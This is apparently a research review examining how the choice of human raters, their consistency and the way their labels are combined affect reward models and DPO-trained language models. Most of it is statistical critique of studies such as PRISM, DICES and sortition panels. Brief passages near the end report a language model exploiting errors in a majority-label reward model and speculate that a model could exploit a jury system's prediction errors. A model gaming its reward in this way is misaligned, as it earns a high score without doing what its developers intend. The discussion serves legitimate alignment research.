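The last column is calculated from the one before it. The typical error shrinks by a fraction 1 − √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance explained.

So many traits can be statistically significant and explain so little because the study has 15,000 ratings, enough to make even a correlation of 0.02 significant. The test also overstates significance because the regression has a baseline for each prompt but none for each rater. It therefore treats one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent observations about that person's education or politics. The study has only 100 people to compare, and some of the ten traits might not remain significant in a stricter analysis.

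The table slightly understates the effect of rater traits, since some of the variance comes from differences between prompts, which rater traits can't explain. Excluding the 27.3% due to prompt features, traits still account for only 3.2% of the remaining variance, or 9.4% with their combinations.

A person's earlier ratings were more informative. Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that rater's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was shown the whole panel's average scores instead. People therefore differ in lasting ways, but the traits on a recruitment form capture little of the difference.

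For reward modelling, even the 2.3% may be an overestimate, because it describes how strict different kinds of people are in general, and general strictness mostly cancels out in a preference label. A rater who scores every answer ten points more harmful than average will still pick the same answer as the less harmful one. To change a preference label, a trait has to change how someone reacts to particular content. Li and colleagues found such effects but describe them as small. For example, the presence of child harm in a prompt affected ratings by different amounts depending on a rater's race, sexual orientation and politics. General strictness would matter more if raters had to weigh a useful answer against a safer one, or if the developer trained on the ratings directly.

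### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation where this mistake would be easy to make. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of the 23 Black raters in the United States, 70% called the exchange unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. But someone who guessed "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be wrong about a third of the 48 raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gaps in most other conversations are probably smaller.

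In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether knowing a person's demographic group helps to predict how they label text. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. Real groups worked no better than random ones. On an accuracy score out of 100, predictions for women scored 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones, and those for men scored 67.7 and 67.6.

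The model had already learned from each person's other labels, so the test shows that demographics add little when those labels are available. Demographics could still help predict a new rater's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to matter more when the text is about that group.

Panel composition still matters, because a difference too weak to predict individual labels can decide a majority vote. Suppose that 55% of group A and 45% of group B would call an answer harmful. Group membership explains only 1% of the variance in their labels, and guessing by group is right 55% of the time. But a panel of 101 people from group A would call the answer harmful 84% of the time, and a panel of 101 people from group B only 16% of the time. With panels of five, the figures are 59% and 41%.

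Demographic quotas add almost nothing to precision if recruitment is random. When demographic traits explain 2.3% of the variance, the average from a panel of 100 with perfect quotas is about as precise as the average from 102 people drawn at random. Quotas are more useful when recruitment is skewed. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B would label a response "harmful". If the groups are equally common among users but A makes up 80% of the raters, 53% of labels will be "harmful" instead of 50%. The same error recurs on every item where the groups differ in this way, so collecting more labels from the same pool won't remove it.

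Even if a quota puts one Black woman on a panel of five, her judgment should not be treated as that of Black women in general. People with closely related experience can disagree. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability judged AI answers to prompts about disability, with two people assigned to each answer. The pairs disagreed on 27% of the 525 answers. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.31, and it fell to 0.09 for answers that might express pity. Each person also gave the highest harm ratings to the kinds of prompt closest to their own disability, a difference that a quota for "disabled raters" would ignore.

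### When the same person gives different answers

A harm rating has roughly four ingredients:

rating = prompt's average + rater's general strictness + rater's particular view of the prompt + momentary noise

Most datasets contain one rating per person per prompt, so researchers cannot tell a rater's particular view from noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeats and near-repeats in PluriHarms and PRISM. One PRISM rater scored the same routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, they found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version.

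There were only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The panel's average score for the reactor request fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed, so many raters may have seen a real difference between the two versions.

To study the effect on majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency ratio: the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A careful rater who scores serious privacy problems differently from mild ones could therefore be classed as inconsistent.

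They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix describes a smaller effect. They split the raters at the median ratio, simulated panels of five from each half, and compared the majority labels with those of panels drawn from all raters. Using only the more consistent half flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11, and the 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts. Some flips would happen by chance because most of the prompts are borderline, and the researchers report no comparison with a random half of the raters.

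The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Dropping the other half would therefore make the panel stricter, so a filter meant to improve quality can change whose views count. The filter used for DICES carried a similar risk. According to Homan and colleagues, the team flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked at an unusual speed, then checked their answers by hand. In the 350-conversation set, the filter removed 6 of 29 Black raters and none of 22 Latine raters. Those numbers are too small to show bias, but they do show that quality control can leave a group short of its recruitment quota.

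Developers can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from 14 traits of 97 raters, but no trait was significant at the 5% level. About half of the variance that the traits left unexplained was between harm themes and only 11% was between raters, so inconsistency depended more on the topic than on the person.

Raters can also share errors that averaging won't remove. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction. A demographically diverse panel would not cancel such a shift if its members all worked under the same conditions. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no new data.

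### Asking raters about their experience first

What a rater has just been thinking about can also change their ratings. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate the harm of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 to 5. Before rating, 60 of them read a short scenario and discussed their own connection to its theme with a language model. The model turned the conversation into a first-person story, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

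People who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among those who had not (p = 0.029). Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.111 to 0.066. Recruiting people for relevant experience had no detectable effect on harm ratings by itself (p = 0.61). In a sample of written explanations, 51% of those from people who had the conversation drew on the writer's own experience, group membership or knowledge of how such language is used, compared with 21% of the others.

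Immigration posts made up 60% of the ratings in the conversation group and 45% in the other, which could have affected the averages. But the mix of topics can't explain why 25 of the 30 posts received higher harm ratings after the conversation. A more serious concern is that people who have just discussed their experience of prejudice may guess that the researchers want them to notice it. The researchers also wrote ambiguous posts to divide readers by experience, so they consider their results an upper bound for ordinary content.

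Munir and colleagues argue that raters would have agreed more if they had only been following a cue. The posts about gender fit this argument, since their average rating barely changed while the ratings became more spread out. But nobody rated the same posts again later, so the extra disagreement could reflect lasting views or opinions formed on the spot. Either way, a demographic form completed at recruitment would not have captured the change.

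### Treating disagreement as signal or noise

The best evidence that disagreement carries information is that people's past ratings help to predict their later ones, which would not happen if disagreement were only noise. In DIVE, trained safety raters and two automated classifiers failed to flag many of the biased images that the diverse panel judged harmful, so a developer who treated the panel's dissent as error would have continued to miss such images.

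Ghafouri and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that a developer who keeps every label out of respect for different values may train a reward model on accidents of wording, or on opinions people made up because the form required an answer. Their examples are convincing, but inconsistency doesn't always mean a person has no preference. As they acknowledge, someone who chooses one answer three times out of four has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent. Consistent ratings can also be invalid, because a person can misread "helpful" in the same way every time.

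It therefore makes sense to treat disagreement as noise when it depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and as signal when it persists and the rater can give a reason for it. Repeating items can help raters' employers tell the two apart, which they cannot do from demographic labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

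## Experiments that retrain models on different panels

Demographic groups differ slightly in how they rate answers, but training combines thousands of ratings, so these differences could produce a different model. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on ratings from different people. Most such experiments use DPO and so measure changes in the finished language model, but a few retrain an explicit reward model.

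### Separate models for separate groups

Ali and colleagues asked their 1,095 participants to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. An uncensored language model wrote the answers, and some of its prompts told it how to reply, for example as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants received items at random from a single pool, so the groups did not rate different topics.

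The researchers then compared models trained on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated every comparison with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the trained models' answers, scoring toxicity from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as yes or no.

| Groups compared | Quality | Raters' odds of giving a higher rating | Difference between the trained models |
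|---|---|---|---|
| Women, relative to men | Toxicity | 1.22 times | −0.035 |
| Liberals, relative to conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.79 times | +0.049 |
| White, relative to Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.70 times | +0.046 |

The odds come from a regression that controls for the raters' other traits. If 40% of Black raters agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 0.70 means that about 32% of comparable White raters would agree.

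The differences between the models are modest. A gap of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. But training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, so the gap between groups is more than half the effect of training. For toxicity, training on everyone's ratings cut the score by 0.242. The gap between women's and men's models is about a seventh of that, and less than half the gap the researchers produced by changing how they combined conflicting ratings.

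All three differences are statistically significant (p = 0.010 or lower), but the p-values measure how consistent the effect was across seven models trained on ratings from the same people. They don't show that another sample of raters would produce the same result. The study had 138 Black participants, each of whom rated five answers, so the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings from each group. Splitting the raters at random and training a model on each half would show how large a gap arises by chance, but Ali and colleagues report no such control.

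They also trained on each quality only where the groups' ratings had already differed, so the experiment cannot show whether groups that rate alike produce models that behave alike. The effects may also be smaller with other prompts and models. Men and women probably disagree more about gender-related prompts than about most others, and all seven models were uncensored versions, which may be easier to change.

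### Why stricter raters produced higher-scoring models

The results for emotional awareness look backwards. Liberal and White raters gave lower scores, yet models trained on their ratings scored higher.

A group's general strictness mostly cancels out when training compares one answer with another, so the group's average rating doesn't predict what a model will learn. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why liberal and White raters' labels led to higher scores.

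Stricter raters may distinguish more clearly between answers. A lenient rater who gives two answers a 4 each expresses no preference between them. This explanation would fit all three comparisons, because women were also the stricter group on toxicity and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like liberal and White raters do. Each model could then match its own raters equally well, and the grader would still score one higher. Two experts checked 50 of the grader's scores and agreed with 85% of them on average. Random grading errors would make two models look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain a consistent gap. A systematic preference for one group's style could produce the gap, and a check by two people would probably miss that preference.

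Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness cut toxicity by about 0.15, but models trained on liberal or White raters' judgments of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity from their counterparts (p = 0.50 and 0.88). If liberals' labels had simply been a cleaner version of the same signal, their models should also have been less toxic, by roughly 0.09 if the effects on the two qualities kept the same proportion. The study could probably have detected a difference that large. Its absence counts somewhat against the explanation that liberals' labels were clearer, and in favour of the explanation that their taste happened to match the grader's scoring.

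The corresponding result for gender is less informative. Women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change the models' emotional awareness (p = 0.86), but the same calculation predicts a change of only 0.01, which would be hard to detect.

Having human graders from each group score the models could settle this. If Black graders found the models trained on Black raters more emotionally aware, the table would show which group's standard GPT-4o-mini applies, and neither model would be better in general.

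### How the choice of raters changes which model wins

The other main source of evidence is PRISM, which records who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

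PRISM participants also chose what to talk about. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Panels drawn from PRISM therefore differ in the questions they ask as well as in their judgments, which affects every experiment that retrains a model on part of PRISM. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone items from the same pool.

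Kirk and colleagues simulated having a sample of raters choose one of the 21 existing models for everybody, a simpler decision that required no retraining. For each sample, they found the model its members rated highest on average and measured how well that model suited other people. Some samples were representative of the United States or the United Kingdom and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all White, or all aged 45 and over.

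Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that people rated poorly on average. Samples of American men made worse choices for the US population than representative samples of the same size. But samples of 100 White Americans made better choices for the population on average than representative samples did, while leaving non-White people worse off. This may be because an all-White sample contains more members of the majority, so it measures the majority's tastes more precisely.

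No choice of raters could satisfy everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared alongside three others, it had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite, compared with 25% for a random pick.

When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the ten most popular models were hard to separate, which is a reason to doubt conclusions from a single panel of about that size. The results don't show how much a retrained model would vary, because the models date from 2023 and choosing among finished models is a cruder decision than training a new one.

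### Drawing a representative panel by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM to train models on a panel chosen like a citizens' assembly. They wanted the panel to resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, so they set quotas that kept each category within 10% of its share of the population. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. If women make up half of the population, a panel of that size must have between 66 and 79 women. The quotas apply to one trait at a time, so they don't fix the number of, say, older women without a degree.

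Many different panels could meet the quotas, so the researchers used a method called LEXIMIN to choose among them by lottery. LEXIMIN makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. For example, if a pool has eight graduates and two non-graduates, and a panel of four needs two of each, both non-graduates must always serve. The organisers could meet the quotas by always picking the same two graduates, but LEXIMIN gives each of the eight a one-in-four chance.

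The researchers turned this lottery into two training methods. In both, L_i is the average DPO loss over all the comparisons that rater i supplied, so a rater who supplied 80 comparisons counts no more than one who supplied 20. The "Hard Panel" method draws one panel of k members and trains only on their labels:

Hard loss = (1/k) × sum of L_i over the panel's members

The "Soft Panel" method keeps every rater and weights each one by π_i, the probability that the lottery would select that person:

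Soft loss = (1/k) × sum of π_i × L_i over all raters

The average Hard loss over many draws of the lottery equals the Soft loss, because rater i's loss is included in the Hard sum in a fraction π_i of the draws. In the example with ten people, the two non-graduates each have a weight of 1 and the eight graduates each have a weight of 0.25. Non-graduates therefore supply half of the total weight, as the quota requires, although they make up a fifth of the pool.

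The identity is about the losses, so it doesn't guarantee that the two methods produce equally good models, but it does suggest a test. If representativeness is what improves a model, the Soft Panel should do about as well as a typical Hard Panel. It might do better, because it has more data and depends less on a single draw.

Sana and colleagues trained three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in each way. For comparison, they also trained on all of PRISM without weights and on "US-Rep", the part of PRISM from people recruited to represent the United States. They judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times.

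| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Preference pairs | Approximate uses of each pair | Average score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The score is the average number of rival models that GPT-5.2 ranked below a given model. In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the full-data model 61.8% of the time, but the Soft Panel model beat it only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same at all three model sizes.

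### Why the smallest dataset may have won

Representativeness does not easily explain the Hard Panel model's large lead. The Soft Panel targeted the same population and had ten times as many pairs, but its gain over the full data was only about a seventh of the Hard Panel's.

The smaller datasets also did best, which suggests a different explanation. Sana and colleagues trained every model for 3,538 steps, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about twenty through the Hard Panel pairs. The models started as base models, which predict text but have had no training as assistants, so heavy repetition might have taught them to behave more like assistants. GPT-5.2 could have rewarded that behavior regardless of the raters' views.

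Training on the smaller datasets had changed the models' parameters more, so the researchers retrained those models for about 40% fewer steps to make the changes equal in size. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. This makes it less likely that the Hard Panel model led only because its parameters had changed more. But the shorter training still used each Hard Panel pair about 12 times, and two models can change by the same amount in different directions.

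The most informative control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on 145 raters drawn at random, but the paper's appendices do not report one. Their checks on the lottery, the judge and the length of training all concern the same panel. Without a random panel, it is impossible to tell how much of the 61.8% comes from the quotas and how much from the small dataset.

The researchers also drew only one panel, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from luck. Their confidence interval for the 61.8% figure runs from 60.2% to 63.4%, but it covers only uncertainty about the questions and rankings. A second panel might have produced a better or worse model. Training models of three sizes doesn't address this, since all three learned from the same 145 people. Scoring the results in six ways doesn't either, since every method uses the same judge's rankings.

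Sana and colleagues suggest that the Hard Panel beat US-Rep because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of traits and treats similar people equally. But those are properties of the lottery. Once the organisers have drawn a panel, each person is either in it or not, and that panel need not cover rare combinations better than another that meets the same quotas. The two models also differ in that members of the Hard Panel had equal weight, while the researchers describe no such adjustment for US-Rep.

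The panel's nationality makes the result even harder to interpret. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, while 27 were in the United Kingdom and 62 were elsewhere. The researchers accepted this to have enough raters to choose from, but the panel therefore matched the United States in traits such as age and religion without being mostly American. US-Rep was the more American group, but its model did worse on principles that Americans had written.

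If the Hard Panel's win holds up, it would support matching a target population over including as many kinds of people as possible. In Coyne's terms, the Hard Panel is more representative than the full PRISM pool but less diverse, since the pool includes people from 75 countries.

The comparison between the Soft Panel and the full data avoids the problem of repetition, because both used all the pairs for the same number of steps. But the Soft Panel both weights people by their chance of selection and stops those who rated more answers from counting for more. A model trained with equal weight for every rater and no quotas would show how much of the gain comes from each change. Equal weighting alone might account for the whole 2-point advantage.

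An advantage that small could also depend on the judge, GPT-5.2. Its repeated rankings of the same answers were fairly consistent, with an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78, but no human judges took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree with them. GPT-5.2 also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. That preference is too weak to explain the Hard Panel's lead, but a difference in length could account for part of the Soft Panel's.

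The experiment shows that the choice of raters, and of the conversations that come with them, can have a sizeable effect on a model trained with DPO. It also shows that training on a tenth of the data can match or beat training on all of it. It is only weak evidence that demographic quotas explain these results.

### National panels and explicit reward models

Experiments with explicit reward models have mostly compared countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) further trained two existing reward models on PRISM ratings from one country at a time: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It then tested how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer that other participants from the same country had preferred.

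Training an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project on a country's own ratings raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%. The change ranged from a gain of 9.3 percentage points for Mexico to a loss of 2.3 for South Africa. For Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the average rose only from 62.6% to 62.9%.

These gains may not reflect national preferences, because training on any PRISM data might help a reward model judge PRISM conversations, whichever country the raters came from. The small gain for Tülu 3 fits that explanation, since a better reward model would have less to learn about conversations in general. To isolate the effect of nationality, researchers would compare a Mexican-trained model with one trained on an equal amount of data from, say, Canada, and test both on Mexican raters.

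Oh and colleagues also looked separately at the pairs on which a country's raters had disagreed with the original reward model. After training on all of a country's ratings, the OpenAssistant model matched the raters' choices on only 27% of these pairs. Training only on such disagreements raised that figure to 63%, but overall accuracy fell to 47%, which is worse than guessing. A reward model can therefore learn a group's unusual preferences while getting worse at predicting the ones the group shares with everyone else.

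Their own method tries to avoid this by training mainly on disagreements while giving less weight to those in which the original model was most confident. Its best version averaged 63.4% accuracy, 1.3 points above ordinary training. The researchers reason that extreme disagreements are more likely to be errors or outliers. That may often be true, but the same rule would also give less weight to a country's most distinctive views, which could be the reason for consulting its people.

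Such small differences are difficult to measure because individual preferences are hard to predict. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 21,474 preference pairs from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others. The model predicted 64.0% of their choices, and one with about a fourteenth as many parameters scored only three points lower. The test had 5,402 pairs, so the margin of error is at least 1.3 points. A test of this size can reliably detect the effect of a panel's composition only if it changes accuracy by more than that.

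A reward model's good fit to the whole pool can also hide poor results for small groups. *PAFO* (2026) assumes that a reward model trained on mixed data mostly learns the majority's preferences, and trains it further on minority data to produce a specialised version. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that existing reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions over others'. But those models differ in developer, training data and underlying language model, so the comparison cannot show that the choice of raters caused the pattern.

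Stronger national differences appear when the training data is about values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a 92-country survey of people's values. They used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. No respondent rated any AI output, so the preference labels are synthetic.

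The researchers used DPO to train a separate model for each of five countries, then compared the models' answers with an independent study of national cultures. This training brought the models up to 27.7% closer to a country's profile than other strong methods did. One of those methods was DPO on Community Alignment, a human preference dataset designed to capture differences between communities.

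Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which answers were more typical of their country's values, and they favoured the models trained on the survey data. This is a better test than grading by a language model alone. However, the researchers used the 36 prompts on which an automated grader had found the largest differences, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary requests. People also judged what was typical of their country, which may differ from what they would want from a chatbot.

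Together with the small gains from PRISM, this suggests that DPO can teach a model national values if the labels reflect them clearly. Ratings of ordinary conversations may reflect them only weakly, because people also choose answers for their accuracy, length or tone.

### Whether a panel's views spread to unrelated topics

A panel's influence would be more worrying if it extended to topics the raters had not judged. A small experiment at Stanford tested whether people's choices in neutral conversations could pass their country's political and social opinions on to a model. The researchers took PRISM ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, and excluded all conversations in which participants had been told to discuss values or controversies. For each country, they used DPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on about 600 preference pairs, then compared the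 models' answers to international survey questions with the public's answers.

The models showed no reliable tendency to match opinion in their own raters' country more closely. The American and British models matched opinion in their own countries slightly better than in the other countries, by about 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. But all four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, so this advantage could have existed before the training. Comparing how well different models match the same country avoids this problem, and the British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

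The training may have had a slight effect on style. The American model used more colons and the British model more question marks, but only 3 of 22 stylistic features differed reliably. A classifier that used all 22 features identified which model had written a text 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing the more common source.

This is weak evidence against transfer, because a model that small may have learned little from 600 pairs. Participants had also chosen their own topics, so both the conversations and the labels differed between countries. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes a better-controlled design for AI judges. A neutral model writes sequences of numbers, a judge model told to favour a particular animal chooses between them, and the neutral model then trains on those choices. The numbers have nothing to do with animals, so any shift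 towards the judge's animal must come through the labels. With human raters, the closest equivalent would be to have every national panel judge the same answers to the same neutral prompts.

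## Experiments on combining conflicting labels

A developer who recruits a diverse panel can still lose much of its diversity when combining several ratings into one training label. Some experiments keep the same raters and change only how their ratings are combined, which can affect the trained model more than the choice of raters does. Others show that even keeping every label may not preserve the raters' disagreement, because an ordinary reward model cannot represent a split opinion.

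### Five ways to use the same ratings

Ali and colleagues prepared their toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version. The table shows the result of each method when three raters score an answer 1, 1 and 4 on the five-point scale.

| Rule | Labels from ratings of 1, 1 and 4 | Labels in the dataset | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 1, 1 and 4 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
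| Rounded average | 2 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority | 1 | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater | 1 or 4 | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | None | About 260 | −0.039 |

The figure of 260 assumes that raters disagreed about toxicity in 85% of cases, which was the average rate for the five qualities. The counts are also only a rough guide to the amount of training data, because DPO learns from pairs of answers with different ratings.

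Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that apparent noise among raters may be an essential safety signal, and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority views.

Differences in dataset size could more simply explain part of the gap. The full dataset has three times as many labels as the majority version and about 21 times as many as the consensus version. A model trained on 260 labels would probably learn little even if disagreement carried no information.

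Dataset size cannot explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, since both rules give one label to each of the same 1,761 answers. But the result for averaging also counts against the researchers' explanation. Averaging hides disagreement, because ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same label as two ratings of 3. If models needed training data that showed the disagreement, averaging should have done much worse than keeping every rating, but it came within 0.013 of it.

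A more likely reason is that averaging uses every rater's rating. The average of three independent ratings has about 58% as much random error as a single rating. Majority voting helps much less with so few raters. When two raters disagree, neither has a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so the result is just one rater's rating. The same happens when three raters give three different ratings. This would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater.

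The experiment is therefore good evidence against throwing ratings away, but weak evidence that disagreement itself improves a model. Training on three copies of each average would test the effect of disagreement more directly, because the datasets would be roughly equal in size.

Coarser scales also discard information. When Ali and colleagues kept all the ratings but merged the five points into three, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.225. With only "agree" and "disagree", the reduction was 0.198, though this version also left out neutral ratings and so had less data.

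The results show only which rule made models less toxic, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. A developer who wanted to represent the raters would need a different test, because if a third of them consider an answer harmless, a model that never gives it reflects only the views of the other two thirds.

### Choosing a jury from predicted raters

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed keeping raters separate until someone uses the model. Their system judges whether online comments are toxic, in four steps:

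1. It learns to predict how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's demographic traits and that person's past ratings. Film recommendation systems work in a similar way.
2. The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example six women and six men.
3. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them.
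4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the juries' averages.

If five juries average 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and anything above 1 counts as toxic, the median of 1.1 gives a verdict of "toxic", but the developer can see that two of the five juries would have decided otherwise. Despite the name, the juries involve no deliberation, because each juror's score is a prediction about a person who rated alone.

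Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding demographic traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each person's identity reduced it to 0.61. Traits therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits the evidence that people's past ratings predict their later ones better than demographics do.

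The ordinary classifier also fitted some groups worse than others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury system. Predicting individual raters' scores helped even when the goal was a plain average. For comments with ten raters, the jury system's prediction of the average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

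The researchers asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to compose a jury for an imaginary platform. In the juries they analysed, from 16 moderators, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-White raters in the dataset, whose raters were 74% White. Using these juries changed 14% of classifications.

The 14% figure compares the juries with a standard classifier, so some of the changes may come from predicting individual raters' labels and not from who sat on the jury. Comparing against a jury with the same mix of people as the original dataset would separate the two effects. The figure also measures only how often decisions changed, so it doesn't show that the communities would have preferred the new ones.

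A developer could use the same method for reward modelling by treating the jury's rating of an AI answer as its reward. The developer could then change the panel without collecting new labels, or give some seats to the people a particular prompt concerns. But most raters in this dataset supplied only about 20 ratings, so the system fills the gaps with the opinions of similar people. Taking the median protects against a few badly predicted jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them. A language model in training might learn to exploit such an error.

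### Contested answers that score like agreed ones

In principle, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every label should give two answers similar scores when raters split evenly between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether this happens with new pairs of answers, using the datasets MultiPref, which has four raters for each pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

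The researchers read samples of the contested pairs to work out why raters disagreed. The most common reason was length or level of detail, which contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively. These figures depend on the researchers' own interpretations, on which they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). Still, the figures suggest that much of the disagreement was about taste, so a majority label would often record the more common taste as better quality.

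Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on majority labels and on all labels. Using all labels made the models less confident, even where raters agreed. The average probability that the model gave to its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs with a clear favourite, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters called a tie.

Neither kind of model produced scores that separated contested pairs from agreed ones. When one pair of each type was compared, the contested pair had the smaller gap in scores 46% of the time with the majority-trained model and 44% with the model trained on all labels, both below the 50% expected by chance.

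This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which considered a single pair from the training data. For new pairs, the model has to predict from the text how raters will split, and its scores represent such disagreement poorly. Two answers can get the same score because everyone finds them equally good, or because half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

Keeping the split among raters still has some benefits. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same three-billion-parameter model on majority labels and on the share of raters who chose each answer. Neither method consistently produced the more accurate model. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, majority labels did better with the MultiPref dataset (75.9% against 71.7%), and shares did better with the HelpSteer3 dataset (79.4% against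 77.7%).

Shares gave more realistic probabilities on a second benchmark, PPE-P. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The MultiPref model scored 0.236 with shares and 0.295 with majority labels, so majority labels made it worse than always predicting 50%. The HelpSteer3 model scored 0.267 with shares and 0.285 with majority labels.

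Majority labels also did worse in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model and judged the results with a larger reward model. The language model soon began to exploit errors in the reward model trained on majority labels. Its performance did not decline as quickly with the reward model trained on vote shares. This fits the theory that majority voting exaggerates differences in score, though the result comes from one small language model and an automated judge.

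### Whose opinions the single score favours

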